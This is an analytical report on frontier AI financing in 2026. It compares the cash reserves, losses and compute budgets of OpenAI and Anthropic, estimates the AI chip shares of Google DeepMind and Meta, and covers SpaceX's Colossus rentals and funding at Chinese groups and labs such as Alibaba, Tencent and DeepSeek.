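In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. These figures come from leaked accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. They are more reliable than most leaked figures because auditors had checked them.

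Close to half of the $34 billion, or up to $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar computing budget of about $17 billion for 2025. The match may be partly coincidence, since OpenAI also bought computing elsewhere and may have paid Microsoft for other things.

In 2025 the two labs had similar losses relative to their revenue. OpenAI had an operating loss of $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic lost $1.76. OpenAI's revenue was almost three times Anthropic's. Within a year Anthropic was covering its own costs, which would have been hard to predict from the 2025 figures.

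OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.4 billion, of which $20.9 billion was its operating loss and $39.5 billion arose outside its operations. Two correct reports of a quarterly loss at OpenAI can therefore differ by billions of dollars if one gives the net loss and the other the operating loss. An adjusted loss that also leaves out share-based pay would be smaller than the operating loss. All three are different measures from cash burn, which is the amount by which a company's cash payments, including capital expenditure, exceed the cash it takes in from its business.

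OpenAI is expected to burn about $45 billion in cash in 2026, or more than $11 billion a quarter. This projection comes from press reports, so it is weaker evidence than the 2025 accounts. It is consistent with OpenAI's computing budget of about $50 billion for the year, some $33 billion more than in 2025. Adding that increase to the 2025 operating loss gives a gap of about $54 billion. If other costs stayed the same, revenue growth of $9 billion would reduce the gap to $45 billion. Other costs have probably risen, so revenue must have grown by more than that for the projection to hold.

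The $50 billion is nearly four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI can commit that much because investors have been willing to fund it. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a site that does not name its authors. Investors in that round therefore received about 14% of the company.

It is uncertain how much of that money OpenAI still has. If investors paid the full $122 billion in March and OpenAI has since burned $45 billion a year, about $92 billion was left at the end of November. But investors often pay for large rounds in instalments, or only once the company meets certain conditions. For example, Google's pledge to put another $20 billion into Anthropic depends on performance targets, according to Hindustan Times. If OpenAI had received only half of the $122 billion by the end of November, about $31 billion was left.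 Neither estimate includes the cash OpenAI held before March or any money from its autumn 2026 fundraising.

### A year without outside money

The table shows what each lab would need to keep its research going for a year at its recent pace if investors and lenders refused to give it any more money from December 2026.

| US$ billion, one year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research compute | 26 | 25 |
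| Cash from the business before research compute | about 26 | about −20 |
| **Needed from reserves** | **about 0** | **about 45** |
| Cash in hand | about 250 | 31 to 92 from the March round, plus other holdings |
| Evidence | Unaudited company accounts; research share estimated | Leaked projections; cash estimated |

The figure of −$20 billion comes from adding OpenAI's research compute back to its cash burn, as in the Larkfield example. OpenAI would still lose $20 billion a year if it stopped all research compute. This probably makes the underlying business look worse than it is. Some of the $45 billion cash burn may be going into data centres for later years, which OpenAI could postpone. It could also spend less on marketing or free users, but might lose customers to rivals. The $25 billion for research compute is uncertain too, and if it were $30 billion, the business would be losing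 $15 billion before research.

At its 2026 rate of spending, OpenAI could last about two years with $92 billion or about eight months with $31 billion. Either way, it could probably get through most of a year without cutting its research, but it could not plan to increase computing as it has every year so far.

The figure of zero for Anthropic is also too simple, because its computing contracts do not allow it to hold spending at the current level. A better estimate uses the $70.7 billion of commitments falling due. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, it would total about $68 billion over the year. Costs other than computing, excluding share-based pay and similar items, were running at about $18 billion a year. That would leave about $50 billion to pay a bill of at least $70.7 billion, so Anthropic would have to take about $21 billion from its reserves. If revenue halved and no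 other costs fell, it would have to take about $55 billion, which is still less than a quarter of its cash.

Both calculations treat the contracts as fixed, although Anthropic could cancel some of them. They also leave out any further computing Anthropic might buy at short notice.

The outlook beyond one year is less secure. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 total about $447.5 billion, an average of $105 billion a year, according to CNN Chile. If sales and other costs stayed at the third quarter's level, the company would fall short by an average of $55 billion a year, and its $250 billion would last between four and five years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company in this business can go bankrupt by misjudging its growth by a single year. With the November money, Anthropic would have more than a year to adjust.

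These calculations cover what the labs would need to carry on, which differs from the most they could spend on research without outside money. Larkfield kept a quarter of its cash in reserve and spread the rest over three years, so it used a quarter of the total each year. By that rule, Anthropic could use about $62 billion a year from its cash. Adding $26 billion from the business would bring what it could spend without outside money to close to $90 billion a year, more than three times what it now spends on research compute. Without the November share sale, that total would have been about $59 billion.

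Under the same rule, OpenAI could spend $23 billion a year from its $92 billion reserve, but its business would use up $20 billion of that. That would leave $3 billion a year for research compute, less than OpenAI spent in 2024. OpenAI would probably spend its reserve faster and hope that investors returned, or shrink the loss-making parts of its business, rather than cut research so deeply. But the result shows how much of its research depends on investors.

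Anthropic might not be able to turn $90 billion into research either. It already has too few chips for its customers, and it pays a premium for any it gets quickly. For the next year or so, the supply of computing power may limit its research more than money does.

### What smaller American labs have raised

Other standalone American labs have raised far less. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced $1 billion in September 2024 and reportedly raised another $2 billion in April 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, announced $2 billion that October. These amounts are more than a year old, and the labs may have raised more since.

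Anthropic spent $2 billion on computing about every 19 days in the third quarter of 2026. A small lab might have to make $2 billion last several years and pay its staff from it too. Even if all of it went to research compute, a lab that split its spending as OpenAI did in 2024 would have about $200 million for final training runs, less than half the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run.

xAI, which develops Grok, was once the third large standalone lab but now belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX raised $86 billion in a share sale in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and also earns income from rockets and satellites.

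## How much can the large American technology groups put into frontier training?

Alphabet may invest as much as $90 billion in computing for its AI lab, Google DeepMind, in 2026, and Meta as much as $70 billion for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Both amounts include inference as well as research and depend on outside estimates of how the groups divide their chips. The evidence on total spending is much better because Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX are publicly traded and must publish accounts.

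### What the groups earn and invest

Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all invested more than their businesses brought in, according to their latest figures. The figures in the table are unaudited. Alphabet's come from IBTimes UK, and Meta's and Amazon's come from their October results (Meta, 2026; Amazon, 2026).

| US$ billion | Revenue, Jul–Sep 2026 | Period of cash figures | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex planned for 2026 |
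|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alphabet | 127.6 | Jul–Sep 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 64.6 | Jul–Sep 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Amazon | 201.9 | Oct 2025–Sep 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 220 |

Alphabet plans to more than double its capital spending in 2026, from $91.4 billion in 2025. To meet that plan, it must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter of the year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The most it has spent in a quarter is $51.4 billion. Amazon's planned capital spending rises from $128 billion to $220 billion, but includes robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

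Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). A $5.2 billion payment for an old European Commission fine accounts for more than half of the third-quarter shortfall, so not all of it is due to AI.

Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive in the third quarter and higher than analysts had expected, CNA reports. So far Microsoft has contributed to frontier training mainly by renting computing power to OpenAI, which paid it up to $17 billion in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own large models, but these efforts seem less mature than Google's or Meta's, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

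SpaceX raised $86 billion in its June 2026 share sale, far more than it had been spending on AI. Its AI business, which includes xAI and the social network X, spent $1.2 billion on research in 2024. Its research spending on infrastructure and cloud computing rose by $1.4 billion in 2025. These figures come from SpaceX's listing documents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) draws on.

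The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle (a cloud company that supplies OpenAI) fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. The 2026 figure is 85% below the 2025 average of about $95 billion per half-year.

The five groups' businesses have not weakened as much as their free cash flow. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29% in a year, and the five groups made up for much of the lost free cash flow by borrowing. At the end of September, Alphabet also held $265.1 billion in cash and securities, and Meta held $82.5 billion. Alphabet's reserve is only slightly larger than the roughly $250 billion that Anthropic has after its share sale, but Alphabet can replenish it from its advertising business.

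### Who uses the world's AI chips

The five American groups in Rhodium's count own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Much of it serves other companies or runs work unrelated to frontier models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's computing power the leading labs were using at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in storage or waiting for installation. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six months.

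OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest of any lab's to estimate because OpenAI published the electrical power of the data centres it used, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. It then divided the power among them and got about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10% to 15% of the world's running total. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million.

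The best evidence of Anthropic's computing capacity is a leaked investor memo from its rival OpenAI, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts, nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a wider gap. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them. Anthropic's main site, a campus that Amazon built in Indiana, alone had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100 chips, so Epoch AI was fairly confident that Anthropic's total exceeded one million.

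xAI's computing was mostly in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Company statements and satellite images pointed to about 550,000 H100-equivalents there, and rented capacity brought the total to between 600,000 and 700,000.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, or 20% to 30% of the world's running total. Google and Meta owned another third of the world's AI computing. If their labs could use half of that, the five labs together had less than half of the total.

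Epoch AI published more careful estimates in September. They count the computing available to each lab for research, training and inference.

| Million H100-equivalents | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | 90% interval, Dec 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
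| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

(The September announcement gave SpaceXAI slightly less, at 615,000. The table uses the figure in Epoch AI's methodology.)

The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million, which fits the May estimate. DeepMind may have had more computing power than OpenAI or much less. Its interval is wide because nobody outside Google knows how the company allocates its chips.

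### Why the labs may get only half

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that about half of the group's computing for machine learning went to Google Cloud in 2025. It would be wrong to conclude that DeepMind got the other half. Google Cloud runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and the internal half also has to run search, advertising, maps and translation. Epoch AI therefore estimated DeepMind's share of each half separately:

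> 50% × 35% of the cloud half + 50% × 57% of the internal half = 46% of Google's AI computing

Google provided neither the 35% nor the 57%. For the cloud half, Epoch AI reasoned that Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did, and that all of Anthropic's inference needed fewer than a million H100-equivalents. Google Cloud had around two million, so Gemini probably used less than half of them.

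The 57% is even less certain. Alphabet's research accounts suggest that DeepMind's research is similar in scale to OpenAI's, and Google has strong reasons to keep up with its rivals. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's computing. If that is right, training and the inference for Gemini's consumer products could together take up the entire half of its computing that Google uses internally, leaving nothing for search or advertising. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 32% to 67% for DeepMind's overall share.

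At Meta, the lab competes for AI chips with recommender systems, which are large AI models that choose the posts, videos and advertisements each user sees. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business instead of generative AI. The lab could still have received most of the AI chips, because some core spending has nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of capex goes to AI and 51% to the core business. If the 30% that isn't for AI all belongs to the core business, recommenders get 21% of capex and the lab gets 49%, which is 70% of the AI spending.

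Later evidence suggests that the lab has about half of Meta's chips. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommenders used 50% to 60% of them, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the computing that Meta added that year to the lab. Meta then hired heavily for the lab, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised it "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI settled on 52% for the lab's share, with an interval of 33% to 81%, and calls its choice of range "pretty rough". The lab would have about two and a half times as many chips at the top of that range as at the bottom.

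Frontier work is also hard to define. Some of DeepMind's research may improve Google's advertising, and Epoch AI admits that it can't cleanly separate frontier work from everything else.

### What the shares mean in dollars

If the labs' shares of computing stayed the same in 2026, DeepMind's 46% of Alphabet's $200 billion capex this year (the middle of its planned range) is about $92 billion, with a range of $64 billion to $134 billion based on Epoch AI's interval. For Meta, 52% of $140 billion is $73 billion, with a range of $46 billion to $113 billion.

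These central figures are probably too high, because the groups' capex also covers offices, ordinary servers and other things that a lab doesn't use. But capex leaves out the computing that Meta's lab rents. By the end of 2025, Meta had signed cloud deals with Google, CoreWeave and others that could cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year.

OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about $50 billion. Alphabet may be spending almost twice that on computing for DeepMind, but the two amounts don't show how much computing each lab gets this year, because OpenAI mostly rents chips for the year, while Alphabet buys chips that will last for several. Both amounts include inference. If DeepMind splits its computing evenly between research and inference, as OpenAI did in 2025, Alphabet is investing up to $46 billion in research compute this year.

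Alphabet's accounts provide a partial check in a line called "Alphabet-level activities", which the company says consists mainly of shared AI research. It grew from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025, and was $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The line also includes salaries and some legal and charitable costs. It counts the yearly depreciation of chips instead of their purchase price, so it should be much smaller than the capex figure.

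OpenAI's research expenses in 2025 were similar, at $19 billion. But Google designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so Epoch AI estimates that an H100-equivalent costs it less than $1 an hour, half the usual rental price. If half of the $16.8 billion went to computing, it would have paid for about a million H100-equivalents running all year. Epoch AI thinks that may be too high, but it estimates that OpenAI used about 900,000 for research. DeepMind probably did research on at least a comparable scale for less money.

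### How a group can carry a lab for years

Meta's virtual-reality and smart-glasses division, Reality Labs, is an example of how long a group can fund a business that loses money. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026, less than it lost in 2025, and covers the losses with advertising revenue. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was only slightly larger than that forecast, at $20.9 billion, but OpenAI had to find investors to cover it.

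Alphabet's quarterly spending on shared AI research is equal to about 7% of its advertising revenue, which was $82 billion in the third quarter. It could keep paying for that research even if investors stopped funding AI.

A group may also benefit from its lab before the lab has any customers. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, says AI is already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue through better recommendations and more time spent on the company's apps (ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026)). But most of this revenue must come from recommender systems, since Meta released its first frontier model only recently, so it is a better reason to spend on AI in general than on the lab.

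### Chips that customers are already paying for

The funding-capacity formula gives Alphabet about $235 billion a year, without any new borrowing or share sales. Its operating cash flow in the third quarter, excluding the European fine, comes to $190 billion at an annual rate. Subtracting 2025 depreciation of $21 billion, a rough guide to the investment needed just to keep the business running, leaves $169 billion. Under the same rule as for Larkfield, Alphabet could also use a quarter of its cash each year, which adds $66 billion.

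Alphabet could spend all of this on research compute only if it stopped buying chips for its cloud customers. Google Cloud had a $561 billion backlog of signed but undelivered business in October, according to CNA, and it needs chips to fulfil those contracts. Ashkenazi expects just over half of the group's machine-learning computing to go to the cloud business in 2026. If half of the year's planned capex has to go to cloud customers, the ceiling falls by $100 billion, to about $135 billion. That also has to cover chips for search, advertising and Gemini's one billion users, so probably less than $100 billion is left for research.

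Cloud customers are also profitable. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 36%, and Amazon's cloud business had a margin of 39%. When Google gives DeepMind a chip for an experiment, it can't earn that profit by renting the chip out. Demand is so strong that Google rents computing from other companies while renting its own chips to Anthropic, DeepMind's competitor. S&P Global (2026) reports that the outside computing costs Google more than using its own.

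Amazon rents out its AI chips to an even greater extent. It had installed 1.4 million of its own Trainium2 chips by early 2026. If those chips made up half of Anthropic's power capacity, which Epoch AI considers plausible, Anthropic was using about 58% of them. Some of Amazon's $220 billion of capex therefore pays for Anthropic's frontier training, so adding that capex to Anthropic's computing bill would count the same chips twice.

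### What shareholders will accept

Alphabet's shares fell 10% after its third-quarter results, and Amazon's fell 7%. Alphabet plans to raise capex significantly again in 2027, and one investment manager told CNA that capex of $300 billion could scare the market. But investors don't always punish heavy spending. Meta's shares rose almost 6% on the day it reported negative free cash flow, because its results beat forecasts, whereas Alphabet had just missed its advertising forecasts.

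Dividends use little of the groups' money. In the third quarter, Meta paid $1.4 billion in dividends and spent $34.9 billion on capex. Shareholders limit a group more through the price they will pay for new shares and through their power over its managers. They have little such power at Meta because Zuckerberg controls the company. Meta is planning a class of non-voting shares that would let it raise cash without reducing his control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

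### Why SpaceX rented out Colossus

SpaceX has gone further than the other groups in renting out computing that its own lab had been using. Until May 2026, SpaceXAI had Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 to itself. SpaceX then agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, two and a half times the $6 billion invested in Colossus in 2024, though the deal also covers newer chips.

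Google and the open-weight lab Reflection AI later became tenants too. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026, and Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month for a smaller share. Together the three contracts are worth about $28 billion a year, more than either OpenAI or Anthropic spends on research compute.

The 110,000 chips Google rents are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, so Google pays roughly $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. At that price, SpaceX forgoes $3.9 billion a year in rent for every 100,000 H100-equivalents it keeps for training its Grok models. Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, so it could presumably earn more from the chips than SpaceXAI could.

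SpaceXAI ended up with more computing than before because Colossus 2 was growing faster than SpaceX was renting it out. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, of which 1.1 million remained available to SpaceXAI, up from about 640,000 at the end of 2025. Google's share has since reduced what is left for Grok, but Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach 1.8 million by early 2027.

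Either side can end the Anthropic contract at short notice from early 2027. SpaceX could then take the chips back for its own lab, but it would lose $15 billion a year in rent. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another tenant or pay for the chips out of its other businesses.

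## How much can Chinese companies draw on?

Rhodium Group forecasts that Chinese companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, roughly a sixth of the American total. Two of the largest investors, Alibaba and Tencent, now spend far more on computing than their businesses bring in. DeepSeek, a standalone lab, has raised about $23 billion in 2026, a fifth of what Anthropic received from its November share sale.

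Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu publish accounts because their shares trade on stock exchanges. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot are private, so outsiders rely on company registers, leaks and press reports. Conversions from yuan use 6.7 to the dollar, the rate Rhodium's figures imply, unless another rate is given.

### Where the $139 billion comes from

Rhodium surveyed 13 companies of four kinds:

- the technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
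- the equipment maker Huawei and the state telecom companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom
- the labs MiniMax and Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu)
- the data-centre operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is not among the 13 companies listed. But Rhodium names ByteDance's raised spending plan as the largest contributor to this year's growth, so the total must cover more than those 13.

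The spending plans of China's big groups and telecom companies together imply 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) of AI capex in 2026. That is 103% more than in 2025, which puts 2025 at about $69 billion. This is a forecast, and companies may spend more or less than they plan. Rhodium forecasts $193 billion of AI capex for 2027. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had total capex of 208 billion yuan ($31 billion) in the first half of the year, more than Rhodium says was expected in January.

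Rhodium compares the $139 billion with about $800 billion of investment in American data centres in 2026. The ratio is 17%, hence Rhodium's range of 15% to 20%. The comparison is loose because the $139 billion is for AI infrastructure, while the $800 billion is for data centres in general.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a lower figure for China, about $100 billion, but it covers only four technology groups. Rhodium also counts telecom companies, Huawei and data-centre operators, which could account for most of the difference. The narrower figure is more useful for frontier training, since a telecom company's data centres mostly serve other customers.

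Even the $100 billion is far more than the groups' labs can use. Epoch AI estimates that Google's and Meta's labs get about half of their companies' AI computing. If the four groups' labs get the same share, the groups are investing about $50 billion this year in computing for frontier models, including inference. Alphabet alone may be investing $92 billion for DeepMind.

### Why Chinese AI earns so little

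All Chinese AI models together had a revenue run rate of about $10.7 billion when Rhodium wrote its report, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. ByteDance accounted for about $4 billion of the Chinese total, Alibaba for $2.4 billion, Moonshot for $1 billion, MiniMax for $0.8 billion and DeepSeek for $0.5 billion, according to a summary of the report in 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026).

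One reason is price. A standard task costs 4 to 50 cents on most leading Chinese models, but $2 to $4 on Anthropic's best. Many Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, so any cloud company can run the models and keep the income. And Chinese consumers are used to getting software free. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan ($150,000) a day, mostly from shopping commissions. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has about four times as many users and earns an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertising.

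*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) points out that the labs' revenue of $10.7 billion covers less than 8% of this year's planned investment. That comparison makes the problem look worse than it is, because much of the investment supports other businesses. Tencent's advertising revenue, for example, rose 22% to 43.6 billion yuan ($6.5 billion) in the second quarter, and the company attributes part of the rise to AI. The $10.7 billion excludes this advertising revenue and the rent that cloud customers pay for chips.

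But renting out computing is also less profitable in China. Alibaba's cloud business had a profit margin of 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 39% at Amazon's and 34% at Google's (Alibaba measures profit slightly differently). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thinks 20% is possible.

### What Alibaba and Tencent have left

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan ($25 billion) in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, Alibaba and Tencent alone had a free cash flow of minus 103.5 billion yuan ($15.4 billion), according to results in City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*.

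| US$ billion, Jul–Sep 2026 | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 40.5 | 30.9 |
| Capex | 7.5 | 12.1 |
| Free cash flow | −5.1 | −10.3 |
| *Implied operating cash flow* | *2.4* | *1.9* |
| Capex as a share of revenue | 19% | 39% |

(City News Service converts at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, so its own dollar figures are about 6% lower.)

Tencent's $1.9 billion of operating cash flow greatly understates the strength of its business, which made a net profit of $9.5 billion in the quarter. The gap probably comes from prepayments for computing, which reduce operating cash flow without appearing as capex.

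Sources disagree about how to count these prepayments. In the second quarter they came to about 51 billion yuan ($7.7 billion), and capex was 59 billion yuan ($8.9 billion). NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2* counts the prepayments as part of capex. Rhodium, citing Tencent's disclosures, counts them separately, within operating cash flow. Rhodium's treatment better explains why cash flow fell so far below profit in the third quarter. If Rhodium is right, capex alone understated Tencent's second-quarter spending on computing by almost half.

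On that reading, Tencent's business generated about 97 billion yuan ($14.5 billion) in the second quarter before capex and prepayments (−13.8 + 59.3 + 51.4). That is $58 billion at an annual rate, less than a third of Alphabet's $190 billion. This money has to cover Tencent's research compute, its servers for existing services and the chips it rents to cloud customers, unless Tencent uses its savings or raises money.

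Alibaba has higher revenue than Tencent but a weaker business to draw on. Its quarterly operating cash flow of $2.4 billion, less than $10 billion at an annual rate, is a sixth of Tencent's. A price war with the delivery and shopping companies JD.com and Meituan cut the adjusted profit of its e-commerce business by 44% in its 2026 financial year. Its AI applications lost 14 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) in the second quarter, on revenue of 3 billion yuan. Rhodium warns that the companies' older businesses depend on Chinese households, whose spending is slowing.

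In the third quarter of 2026, Alibaba's capex was three times its operating cash flow. In December 2025, an analyst at UBS Securities had estimated that capex took 50% of the big Chinese cloud companies' operating cash flow, compared with 71% in the United States, and thought an AI bubble in China unlikely, according to Yicai Global's *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*.

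### Why the groups borrow from banks

American groups have filled the gap mainly with long-term bonds. Chinese groups use bank loans and new shares, even though bonds would be slightly cheaper than loans. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, while Tencent and Baidu paid about 2.6% on long-term yuan bonds. The five big American groups pay about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. Borrowing $10 billion at Tencent's loan rate instead of the American bond rate would save $160 million a year.

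Companies prefer banks partly because banks ask for less disclosure than bond investors do, according to 虎嗅网's account of the report. Banks also like data centres as collateral.

In September ByteDance reportedly took out a $29.6 billion offshore loan from about 30 banks. That is more than OpenAI or Anthropic spends on research compute in a year, though ByteDance also needs computing for Doubao, its video apps and its cloud customers. Its cloud business handles about half of the text that models process on China's public clouds. Douyin's advertising alone would bring in more than $50 billion a year at the estimated daily rate. ByteDance may well be able to put more into frontier models than any other Chinese company, but without seeing its accounts, outsiders can't tell how much of its revenue is left after costs.

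Alibaba raised about $10.2 billion from a share placement after its capital spending rose 75% in the second quarter, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

The groups can still borrow more. They hold more cash than debt and could issue more bonds abroad, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's, cited in Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). A month after Rhodium's report came out, Tencent was planning to sell bonds in dollars and offshore yuan, according to a headline in The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. The groups may not continue to prefer borrowing from banks if they need sums like ByteDance's every year.

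### Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot

Standalone labs have few assets that a bank would accept as security, so they depend on investors. In 2025, Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek raised 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) between them. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) from private investors and share sales.

Z.ai's listing documents show a net loss of 2.4 billion yuan for six months of 2025 ($333 million at that year's rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar), more than twelve times its revenue. MiniMax's show a loss of $512 million for nine months of 2025, nearly ten times its revenue, according to The Business Times' *China's cash-hungry tech firms rush to tap Hong Kong markets*. The two companies' January 2026 listings in Hong Kong were small. Together with two chipmakers' listings in the same fortnight, they raised HK$17.7 billion ($2.3 billion at 7.8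 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar).

Revenue has grown quickly since, but margins have shrunk. From 2025 to the first half of 2026, gross margin fell from 41% to 26% at Z.ai and from 25% to 18% at MiniMax. At a revenue run rate of $0.8 billion, an 18% margin leaves MiniMax about $144 million a year for research, staff and all other costs except serving customers. It spent about that much on research compute alone in the year to September 2025.

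Both companies therefore need to keep raising money. In July, Z.ai sold a large block of new shares and MiniMax completed a cross-border fundraising, according to 21世纪经济报道's *外资重估中国AI产业链* (2026). At Z.ai's mid-June market value of $95 billion, selling a tenth of the company would have raised about $9.5 billion. By November, both companies' shares had fallen to about a tenth of their peaks, City News Service reports, and the same stake would have raised perhaps $1 billion.

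Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is still private. Investors valued it at $4 billion at the end of 2025 and about $50 billion in August 2026. It plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to am730's *內地AI科企爭上市 月之暗面赴港IPO DeepSeek擬登滬科創板*. Its valuation doesn't show how much cash it has to spend, though. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, another lab, raised about 90 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to *超3000亿！中国AI创企半年猛吸金，77笔上亿融资流向谁？* (杨, 2026). DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan of that, so Moonshot and StepFun together raised about 40 billion yuan, or roughly $6 billion.

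Moonshot's foreign revenue may grow. More than half of its revenue already comes from foreign users, and it is negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from services based on its Kimi K3 model. K3 is free to download but too large for most companies to run themselves.

Investors worldwide have put far less into Chinese AI than into American AI. 杨 counted 77 Chinese AI fundraisings of more than 100 million yuan in the first half of 2026, totalling 126 billion yuan ($19 billion), and 71 American ones, totalling 2.46 trillion yuan ($367 billion). By another count, Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 300 billion yuan in the same period, but that count includes smaller deals and more robot and chip makers.

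### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose profits from trading Chinese shares paid for DeepSeek's research. It took no money from outside investors until June 2026, when it closed a funding round that The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China's bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026) puts at $7.4 billion.

Much of that money came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) of his own, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Tencent contributed about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Chinese reports give a slightly higher total for the round, 51 billion yuan. If that total is right, outsiders supplied 31 billion yuan ($4.6 billion).

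DeepSeek was seeking investors for its second round in July when notes from an earlier meeting with Liang leaked. Liang told prospective backers to hold off, according to *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026). DeepSeek later resumed fundraising and raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then higher.

Company records now show that DeepSeek's second funding round went through. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that 31 investors joined a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. The records don't include the price they paid, but press reports put the round at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) and DeepSeek's value at 615.5 billion yuan. The partnership's stake would be worth 106 billion yuan at that valuation, so the reported numbers are consistent with the records. Tencent and CATL each put in 10 billion yuan.

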